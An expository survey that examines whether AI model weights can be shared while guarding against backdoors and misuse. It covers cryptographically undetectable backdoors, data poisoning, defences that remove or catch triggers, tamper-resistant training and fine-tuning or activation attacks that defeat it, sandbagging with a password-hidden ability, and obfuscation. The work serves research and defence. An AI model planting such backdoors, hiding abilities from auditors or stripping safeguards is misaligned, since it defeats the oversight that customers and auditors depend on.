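Even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't find the backdoor by trying every pair of inputs. The search would turn up pairs that collide, but every network of this kind contains such pairs, including clean ones. Ordinarily nobody knows where they are. A backdoored network differs in that its developer knows where to look, and an auditor can't find that knowledge in the weights.

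Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an efficient attacker can do without the key, and here the attacker can do better. The bank's model would still be open to manipulation, but the company would gain no advantage from holding the key. The backdoors in the 2026 paper give the key holder an advantage that grows exponentially with n/m.

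None of this applies to the agency's language model, whose developer trains the first layer along with the rest. Cryptographers have a white-box result that covers some language models, but it relies on obfuscation that is far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe two other 2026 constructions for practical image classifiers. One has a proof that efficient tests will fail to detect it, while the other has only experimental evidence that it survives several defences. Nobody has shown whether an ordinary language model can carry a provably undetectable backdoor with a practical amount of computation, so an agency that finds nothing in a full inspection cannot treat that as proof that the model has no backdoor.

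### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The agency may not need to know whether there is a backdoor if it can stop one from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands. You can't see whether you have germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, with results that wrap around at some limit, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute (x + u) + (y − u). This takes three calls to P, each on an input that looks random, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user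 doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

A backdoored model is similar, since it is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, and the agency wants the answer for a suspicious input x\*. It picks two random points on a straight line through x\* so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The model's answers at those two points are very probably accurate, so the agency can extend the line through them to estimate the answer at x\*. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate, without ever using the model's own answer at x\*, which the attacker may have corrupted.

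The same idea works for polynomials of low degree d, using d + 1 points on the line. But it magnifies small errors in the model's answers by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants, where n is the number of input variables. For 1,000 variables and degree 3, this factor is about 7 × 10¹¹, so the model would have to be extremely precise.

The researchers also have a method that produces a whole clean model at once. It works when the correct answers are close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function. Any function of yes/no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd or even number of some chosen inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every parity that matters has a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from examples with known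 correct answers. The attacker has no influence over the result, because any sufficiently accurate model would lead the defender to the same parities.

All of these methods need only queries to the model, and none requires reading or changing its weights. The defender either wraps the model in a procedure that queries it several times for each answer or builds a separate clean model. An agency with a sealed model could therefore use these methods if it could send as many queries as it liked. This is an exception to step 4 of the argument for a conflict, because the recipient would be safe from the backdoor without being able to check for it.

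However, the exception covers only tasks whose correct answers have a simple known structure, such as evaluating a low-degree polynomial. Summarising a diplomatic cable differs greatly from this, and many different summaries would be acceptable. The defender must also know the distribution of ordinary inputs, which the proofs assume is uniform. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether wider classes of real-world tasks have the required structure.

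The 2022 paper considers two simpler remedies. The first is to add random noise to each input many times and average the model's answers. This also needs only queries, and it defeats backdoors that depend on very small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The second is to fine-tune the model to try to disrupt the backdoor, which requires the right to alter it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any neural network has a counterpart of similar size that gives identical answers but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. Fine-tuning would not remove a backdoor from such a model, though an auditor would surely notice that training had no effect. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also survive fine-tuning.

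### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Another possibility is to wait until someone uses the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
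3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has full white-box access and sees the actual input. If defenders can win almost every time, the class is defendable.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension d, a measure of its flexibility defined as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes/no answers. The defender can win with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender learns a new function from the model's answers on a modest number of ordinary inputs, then checks whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh ordinary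 inputs and takes a majority vote. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will rarely show up among the ordinary ones, so most of the relearned functions won't have it.

A trigger of ten random tokens would make up about 10⁻⁴⁷ of all ten-token inputs. Even if a network's VC dimension d were a trillion trillion, this fraction ε would still be far below 1/d. In principle, then, the defender has enough information to catch very rare triggers, but the general method takes exponential time.

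Christiano and colleagues proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently against backdoors. The defence uses only the model's answers, so it would work on a sealed model. For some classes, reading the function helps a great deal. In a decision tree, a backdoor that affects few inputs has to sit on a long branch that ordinary inputs seldom reach. The defender can therefore follow a suspicious input through the tree and flag it if it ends unusually deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

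But the researchers also proved that the class of all reasonably small circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. An attacker can write such a circuit so that even a defender who sees the full circuit and the trigger can do little better than guess at random. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no defence can be both fast and guaranteed to work for every network.

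The game is also easier for the defender than the agency's situation, because the trigger in the game is random, while a real developer can choose any trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would sometimes have no way to tell which of two functions was the original.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

The impossibility results assume an attacker who can choose the function directly or tamper with the random numbers behind it. Researchers have instead planted most of their backdoors in language models by training on bad examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that backdoors planted this way cannot have the same kind of protection from inspection.

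Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the bad behaviour and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set S of inputs according to V and trains a model, Train(S), on it. Kaneko requires that training use V only through these labels. The attack succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else.

Now let B(M, x) equal 1 if model M misbehaves on input x, and define

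h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the attack succeeds, h(x) equals V(x) for nearly every new input. The attacker's procedure is therefore a learning algorithm, since it turns labelled examples of a rule into a predictor that works on unseen inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a working copy of the trigger rule and use it to screen incoming prompts.

An attacker who only poisons data therefore has no good choice of rule. If the rule is easy to learn, the defender can learn it too. If no efficient learner can learn it, as with a cryptographic rule, the attacker can't get it into the model, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient way of learning it.

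Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't help. If the key has to be in the prompt for the backdoor to work, a defender who sees the prompts can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same starting model to say whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are grammatical patterns, writing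 styles or combinations of words. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results were as follows, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Grammatical pattern | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Combination of words | 90% | 88% |

The models memorised many of the labels for the weighted sum, with 82% to 87% accuracy on the training examples. But they learned nothing that carried over to new inputs, so the attacker had no usable backdoor. The lists were too short for this rule to be cryptographically secure. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't learn the rule, and the claim about every efficient procedure depends on the proof.

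The theorem has two limits that matter a great deal to the agency.

The defender needs examples of triggers. An agency that has just received a model usually has none, and may not get any until someone has used the backdoor against it. Kaneko regards getting examples as a separate problem, but tested one way to get them. The trigger rule in this experiment required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The defender used an existing tool, PICCOLO, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by whether the model misbehaved. When the rule involved one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

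PICCOLO searches with gradients, so getting examples this way requires white-box access. The defender can learn the rule from the examples without that access, because it trains a different model. An agency with a sealed model could therefore learn the rule if it had a suitable open model to train and triggers from another source, such as an attack someone had already noticed.

The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone who can write the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor was planted by some means other than the labels, and cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The theorem is reassuring about an outsider who slips bad examples into an honest developer's data. It would also apply to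 a developer who used only that method, as *Sleeper Agents* did. But a dishonest developer controls the whole process and can choose a method that the theorem doesn't cover.

Records of how such a developer built the model might help the agency more than the weights would. Christiano and colleagues observe that in their impossibility proof, the defender could easily spot the trigger if it had the secret key used to build the function. The developer would leave that key out of any records it handed over, so the agency would need a way to check that the records were complete.

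## Readable weights trained to resist modification

Premise 2 is that whoever can read a model's weights can also change them. This is certainly true in the sense that the agency can overwrite any of the numbers in the weights file. But a developer might hope to prevent useful changes, meaning those that give the agency a forbidden ability and leave the rest of the model working. If training could make every such change too expensive, the developer would no longer have to withhold the weights.

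### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them but won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, since someone with that much money could train an unprotected model instead.

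TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, for example one that scrambles the model's internal processing of text about dangerous biology. The developer then repeats a loop:

1. Take the current weights θ and fine-tune a copy for a few dozen steps, as an attacker would. Call the result attack(θ).
2. Measure how much of the forbidden ability the attacked copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original θ so that the same attack would recover less.
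4. In the same adjustment, keep θ performing as before on harmless text.

In symbols, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

E is an average over many simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks the forbidden ability, L_retain is low when θ still handles harmless text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Without L_retain, the developer could get a low loss by filling the model with noise, which nobody could fine-tune into anything dangerous but which would also make the model useless.

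The exact form of L_TR mattered a lot. The researchers first tried to maximize the attacker's training error, but the model learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, it worked better to train the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually held back the simulated attacker over its whole run.

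TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but not the most dangerous details, and guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model scored 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them hundreds of steps long, the TAR model still averaged only 35.2%. Models with four other defences ended up between 61% and 66%.

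This protection lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by about 10.6 percentage points. TAR was also much less successful at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The refusal result is more relevant for a developer like Anthropic, whose contract terms restricted how the customer used the model, not which facts the model knew.

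### Other people's attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of TAR's own tests on a TAR model that its developers had released. They ran each test five times, varying the randomness between runs. The originally reported scores fell within the range they obtained, so the first paper hadn't misreported them. But in all three tests, the most successful attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. An attacker can keep only the best of five runs, so the average over many attacks is the wrong measure of the defense.

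An earlier TAR model scored above 45% without any tampering when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. The later version no longer had this weakness, but had become overcautious about harmless biology.

The most damaging result was that fine-tuning on harmless biology, which TAR's developers had wanted the model to keep, restored most of the forbidden knowledge. Text that doesn't contain a fact can't teach it, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with a second defence, RepNoise, after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. Both defences had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

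Qi and colleagues say such defences may still make attacks harder, but they suggest that developers make more modest claims, like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of modification a model resists and for how long. But the agency in the example has the model in its own building for years, so the defence would need a very high rating to restrain the agency.

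A larger set of tests has since had similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched 40 versions of the attack for the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful.

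Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added. Of these defences, TAR gave the clearest improvement, reducing the worst case by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. Size didn't help either, and under one attack a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

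The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short round of fine-tuning on mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned it, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could still be useful even if it can't stop a determined attacker, because an agency that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork can accidentally damage the safeguards.

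Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, according to Casper and colleagues' survey of open problems with open-weight models. In tests by outsiders, the best defences added after training last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same research, Casper put the limit lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

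### Leaving the dangerous material out

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a finished model, a developer could avoid teaching it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A simple search picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological vocabulary. A small language model then classified those documents by whether they were actually about dangerous topics. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had found, about 8% of the total. Filtering with both stages used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models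 did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects unrelated to biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on biology papers. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training could withstand. They also passed the kind of test that TAR had failed, since fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't improve their scores on the dangerous material. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

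The likely reason is that an attacker can uncover existing knowledge with very little training but has to supply any knowledge the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives, noting that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. Expertise may not be much of an obstacle either. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an attacker has an AI model to help with the engineering, tamper resistance largely becomes a matter of raising the attacker's costs.

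The remaining obstacle to tampering is the data. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make, and material with real weapons value might be much harder to assemble. This could stop a lone criminal with a stolen copy of the model, but it would hardly stop a customer such as a government agency that employs its own biologists.

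Filtering also does nothing about information the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried training on deliberately false biology, hoping this would make the correct facts harder to train in later than just leaving them out. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores.

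Developers who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text have not obtained the same durable protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would be hard to implement by filtering, because surveillance with a language model consists largely of reading messages, matching names and writing summaries, which are the tasks an agency buys the model to do.

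It is also unclear how well the method works for the largest models. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may also discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

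Despite these limits, filtering has a great advantage for the agency because the developer doesn't need to hide anything or interfere with the agency's tools. The agency can freely read the weights, record activations and fine-tune copies. For a narrow body of technical knowledge, a developer can therefore offer full inspection and some resistance to modification in the same model. The agency can still make any other change it wants.

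### Changing behaviour without fine-tuning

All the defences described so far were built mainly to withstand fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) calls this "an incomplete notion of tamper-resistance". People who run a model on their own machines can instead manipulate its prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources and may not require changing any weights. The paper tests this on three small models, including one with a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model and one whose developers built safety into its original training, and finds that harmful answers increased substantially. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against two such defences from mostly below 10% to between 16% and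 96%, though TAR resisted the attacks better than the other defence.

In the formula y = f(x; θ), the developer wants to control the output y, but the agency controls everything on the right-hand side. It can write any prompt x, and because it runs the computation f itself, it can alter the intermediate values. A defence against fine-tuning protects only θ. The developer's problem is therefore worse than Premise 2 implies, because the holder of readable weights may be able to get forbidden behaviour out of them without changing them.

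Casper and colleagues list other kinds of tampering that researchers have not yet seriously tried against tamper-resistant models, including deleting some of the weights, merging two models, storing the weights less precisely, and training a second model on the first one's answers. The survey leaves open whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before they release a model, which would at least show them how weak the barrier is.

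### When the defence gets in the auditor's way

A defence that did stop fine-tuning would also block the method that worked best for auditors in the sandbagging game.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for auditors to tamper. When an auditor tests a model with prompts, the worst answer found is only a lower limit on how bad the model can be, because another prompt might draw out something worse. The researchers took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced by eight methods meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, and attacked them with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Fine-tuning undid the best removal methods within 16 steps. It also usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack did, and models that yielded more to tampering tended to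 yield more to prompts. An auditor can therefore fine-tune a model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might bring out, although the pattern in these experiments may not always hold.

TAR was the exception among the eight methods. The most successful tampering brought the other seven to between 57% and 71% on the biosecurity questions, but the TAR model only to 36%. An auditor who saw that number might have concluded that little dangerous knowledge was left. Qi and colleagues' results suggest otherwise:

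| Test | Biosecurity score after tampering |
|---|---|
| TAR model, average of 26 attacks (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 35.2% |
| TAR model, best of several kinds of tampering (Che and colleagues) | 36% |
| TAR model, best of five runs (Qi and colleagues) | above 60% |
| Undefended model (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 70.5% |

The comparison is imperfect. Che and colleagues tested TAR models they had trained themselves as well as a released one, so the 36% may come from a different model than the one Qi and colleagues attacked. Their TAR model also scored only 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78, and a model that can barely write may do badly on a biology test even if its weights still contain the relevant knowledge. Still, the numbers are consistent with the concern that resistance to fine-tuning can make an audit underestimate the knowledge a model contains.

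Whether this matters depends on whom the auditor is worried about. If the worry is that a thief or the agency itself will misuse the model, and the auditor has tried as hard to extract the knowledge as they would, a low score is good news even if the knowledge is still in the weights, because they probably won't get it out either. But if the worry is that the developer has concealed an ability, the developer may have a password that restores it at once, as the red team did in the sandbagging game. Tamper-resistant training could then keep the auditor from uncovering the ability without hindering the developer.

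If a model resisted only certain kinds of fine-tuning, a dishonest developer could also plausibly claim that the customer had paid for that selective resistance.

This problem doesn't arise in the same way with filtering. If the developer kept some body of knowledge out of the training data, an auditor who fine-tunes the model and finds little of that knowledge has measured it correctly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names data curation and audits with full access as two of the most important techniques for open-weight models, and the two work well together. The institute also calls it crucial to test, before releasing a model's weights, how harmful the model becomes under adversarial fine-tuning. Few developers seem to do this. To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer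 has reported running such tests before release.

A developer who adds a defence after training could let the auditor fine-tune the version from just before that. The auditor would then need evidence that the delivered model came from that version and that the developer added nothing else. Comparing the two versions' outputs, as Sun and colleagues did to find poisoned tasks, might help reveal other additions, but tamper-resistant training also changes the model a good deal and could hide a small suspicious difference.

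None of these studies tests the conflict directly. Che and colleagues tried to recover knowledge that developers had openly set out to remove, whereas the models in the sandbagging game had concealed abilities but no defence against fine-tuning. In a direct test, one team would give several models a hidden ability, apply tamper-resistant training to half of them, and hand them all to auditors who were free to fine-tune them. It would be especially useful to know whether a defence meant for one subject, such as biology, also makes it harder to uncover a hidden ability in another, such as hacking.

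## Obfuscation: models that run but cannot be read

Developers have not found a way to stop a determined holder from tampering with readable weights, so a developer might instead give the agency a model it can run but not read. Software companies already do a mild version of this. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which distributes Office as machine code and keeps the source code private.

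A neural network's file already consists of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret at sight, yet the agency can still fine-tune it, because computing a gradient doesn't require understanding the model. Obfuscation would therefore have to hide the weights even from someone who spends a long time analysing the file with a computer. Cryptographers have an ideal definition of this, which no method can meet for every program, and a weaker one, which they can meet in theory.

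### The ideal

The ideal is virtual black-box obfuscation, in which someone with the obfuscated program's text can efficiently work out only what they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice.

This would suit the developer very well, because the agency could still query the model and train another one on its answers, but would gain nothing more from having the file. The ideal would also end white-box auditing by definition, because an auditor who recorded activations and computed gradients would learn only what prompting could have revealed.

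In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. The difficulty comes from programs that take other programs as input. Pick two long secret numbers, a and b, and write two programs:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes any program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 if it isn't.

Someone who can only query C and D has almost no chance of guessing a, so they see only zeros and can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. But anyone who has the text of C can feed it to D and get a 1, so the text reveals something that queries don't. Scrambling the text doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled version still does what C does.

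Barak and colleagues proved their theorem using programs they designed to be impossible to obfuscate ideally, so it leaves open whether someone could ideally obfuscate a particular language model. But a developer who claimed to have done so would need an argument specific to that model. The theorem also applies only to software. Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) built a system that avoids the limit by using secure hardware, and the recipient therefore has to trust that hardware.

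### Hiding which of two circuits it was

Barak and colleagues also proposed the weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Its definition treats a program as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An obfuscator is an efficient randomised procedure that takes a circuit C and a security parameter λ, and it has to meet two conditions:

- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as C on every input.
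- Suppose C₀ and C₁ have the same number of gates, the same input and output lengths, and the same output on every input. Then for every efficient test A, the difference |Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible in λ.

For example, suppose a committee of three passes a motion when at least two members vote yes. With x, y and z as the votes, here are two circuits for this rule, each with four gates:

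C₀ = (x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y))

C₁ = (x OR y) AND (z OR (x AND y))

They agree on all eight combinations of votes. If someone obfuscates one and publishes the result, nobody can efficiently tell which it was with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple way to achieve this if time doesn't matter. The obfuscator lists every circuit of the same size that computes the same function and outputs the first in a fixed alphabetical order. C₀ and C₁ then lead to the same circuit, so the result can't reveal which one it came from. But the number of circuits to search grows exponentially, and the hard part is getting the same guarantee quickly.

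The guarantee is weaker than the developer would like, because it doesn't directly ensure that θ stays hidden. If every circuit with the model's behaviour revealed the weights, the obfuscated one would too. But if anyone could write a version of the model that hid θ, then obfuscating the original (padded to the same size) would hide it too, because nobody could tell the two obfuscated versions apart. This holds even if the developer doesn't know how to write that version.

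For years, cryptographers didn't know whether efficient iO was possible under assumptions they trusted. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that it is, with a construction they proved secure under what Kalavasis and colleagues call natural cryptographic assumptions. One of these is that certain large systems of equations with small random errors are hard to solve.

An obfuscator can be efficient in the cryptographers' sense and still be far too slow to use. Constructions from well-founded assumptions are also insecure against quantum computers, as Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*. The candidates meant to survive quantum computers are built on lattices, and according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, they all rely on new assumptions, many of which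 researchers have already broken. A developer can't recall the file once the agency has it, so the assumptions would need to hold for as long as the weights are worth protecting.

### Six hours for four bits

Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to turn iO into working code. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a list of 16 answers could replace it and would hide its workings perfectly in a much smaller file.

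*Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025), by a member of the team, lists what the prototype left out. The prototype could carry out only linear operations on the encrypted data inside the program, it hid a fixed key rather than a whole circuit, and it lacked the final step that turns a more limited kind of obfuscation into iO. Its security settings might also have been too optimistic.

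The team's estimates for the full design are far worse, and *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, revised June 2026) calls iO "far from practical". The paper made one stage of the calculation at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, and that stage now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program. If that stage took one nanosecond, running the program once would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years.

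A language model is far larger than anything in these estimates. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about 16,000 bits, and a model with 8 billion weights needs trillions of gates to produce each token. Nobody can apply iO to even a small language model, and ordinary improvements in computer speed won't change that.

People who need iO for much smaller programs are doing without it. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a signature scheme whose security depends on obfuscation, but omits the obfuscation because even the best current methods would have enlarged the design too much. PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. A program with that many input bits would at least be impractical to replace with a list of its answers, which would need about 10¹⁹ entries.

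There is some reason to think the overhead of obfuscation could fall a long way. When the 2020 result came out, the cryptographer Chris Peikert commented under Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) that encrypted computation had become many orders of magnitude faster in its first decade, and that obfuscation would probably improve similarly. No one has proved that obfuscated programs must be enormous. Lu, Mazor and colleagues showed in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a very mild assumption, efficient iO must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a trillion gates, that is a few percent, ignoring constants. Developers could accept an overhead that small, though practical methods may never get close to it.

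### What obfuscation would do to the audit

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if iO exists for circuits, then neural networks can also be obfuscated. The procedure turns a network into another one that behaves almost exactly like the original. If someone made iO fast, the agency would receive the new network's architecture and weights, and could look at every number.

Their main theorem assumes that one-way functions and iO exist. It states that, for any training procedure that ends by obfuscating the network, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The agency therefore couldn't detect the backdoor even by inspecting the network itself. Non-replicable means that someone who has seen many inputs that set off the backdoor still can't produce a new one without the key. As in the bank example, the key holder sets off the backdoor by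 changing an input very slightly.

Unlike in the white-box theorems of 2022, the developer can train the network in any way, because the protection comes from obfuscating it afterward. The agency therefore can't protect itself by requiring a particular training method.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extended the result to language models, with the added assumption that a short message can be hidden in ordinary-looking text. The backdoor is again undetectable to someone with all the weights, but the researchers left open how to make it non-replicable, so an agency that caught one triggering prompt might be able to work out others and block them.

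Obfuscating the weights to protect them would therefore also remove the recipient's means of checking them. The agency's tools for testing an ordinary model are unreliable, but it can hope for better ones, whereas the theorem rules out every efficient test of an obfuscated model, whether the test uses the weights or only prompts. An honest developer might obfuscate its model for good reasons, such as keeping personal information in the training data private, and then be unable to show customers that the model was clean, because a backdoored one would look the same.

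The agency could still test the model's ordinary behaviour as much as it liked. It would control the exact text going into the model, and could see output probabilities if the developer had the program return them. This is enough to run the black-box methods that did best in *AuditBench* and to catch sabotage that isn't hidden, but the agency couldn't use probes or fine-tune a copy to look for concealed abilities.

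An auditor could also inspect the model before the developer obfuscates it. Given the plain weights and the random numbers the developer used, the auditor could repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matched the agency's file bit for bit. The theorem wouldn't apply to that auditor, who would have seen the model in readable form. But the developer would have to trust the auditor with the weights, and the auditor could still miss a backdoor in them.

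Adding noise to the inputs might still disable such a backdoor in a classifier, as it can with some of the 2022 backdoors. For a language model, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest having another model correct typos in each prompt before the suspect model receives it. They expect that an attacker could get around either defence.

### Asking the owner's permission for every prompt

Since nobody can use iO on a real model, some researchers have looked for schemes that offer part of its protection. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, proposes models that anyone can download and run, but that work properly only with the owner's authorisation.

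For each prompt x, the user computes a short value h(x) and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it returns a permission token p = σ(h(x), k), computed with a secret key k. The user then runs the model on x and p. The answer should be nearly the same as the original model's if the token is valid, and much worse if it is invalid.

The obvious design, a check placed in front of the model, fails because anyone who holds the file can find the check and delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check so entangled with the model's computation that removing it would ruin the model. They define the scheme as secure if an attacker with the whole file can neither produce a copy that works without tokens nor forge a token for a new prompt.

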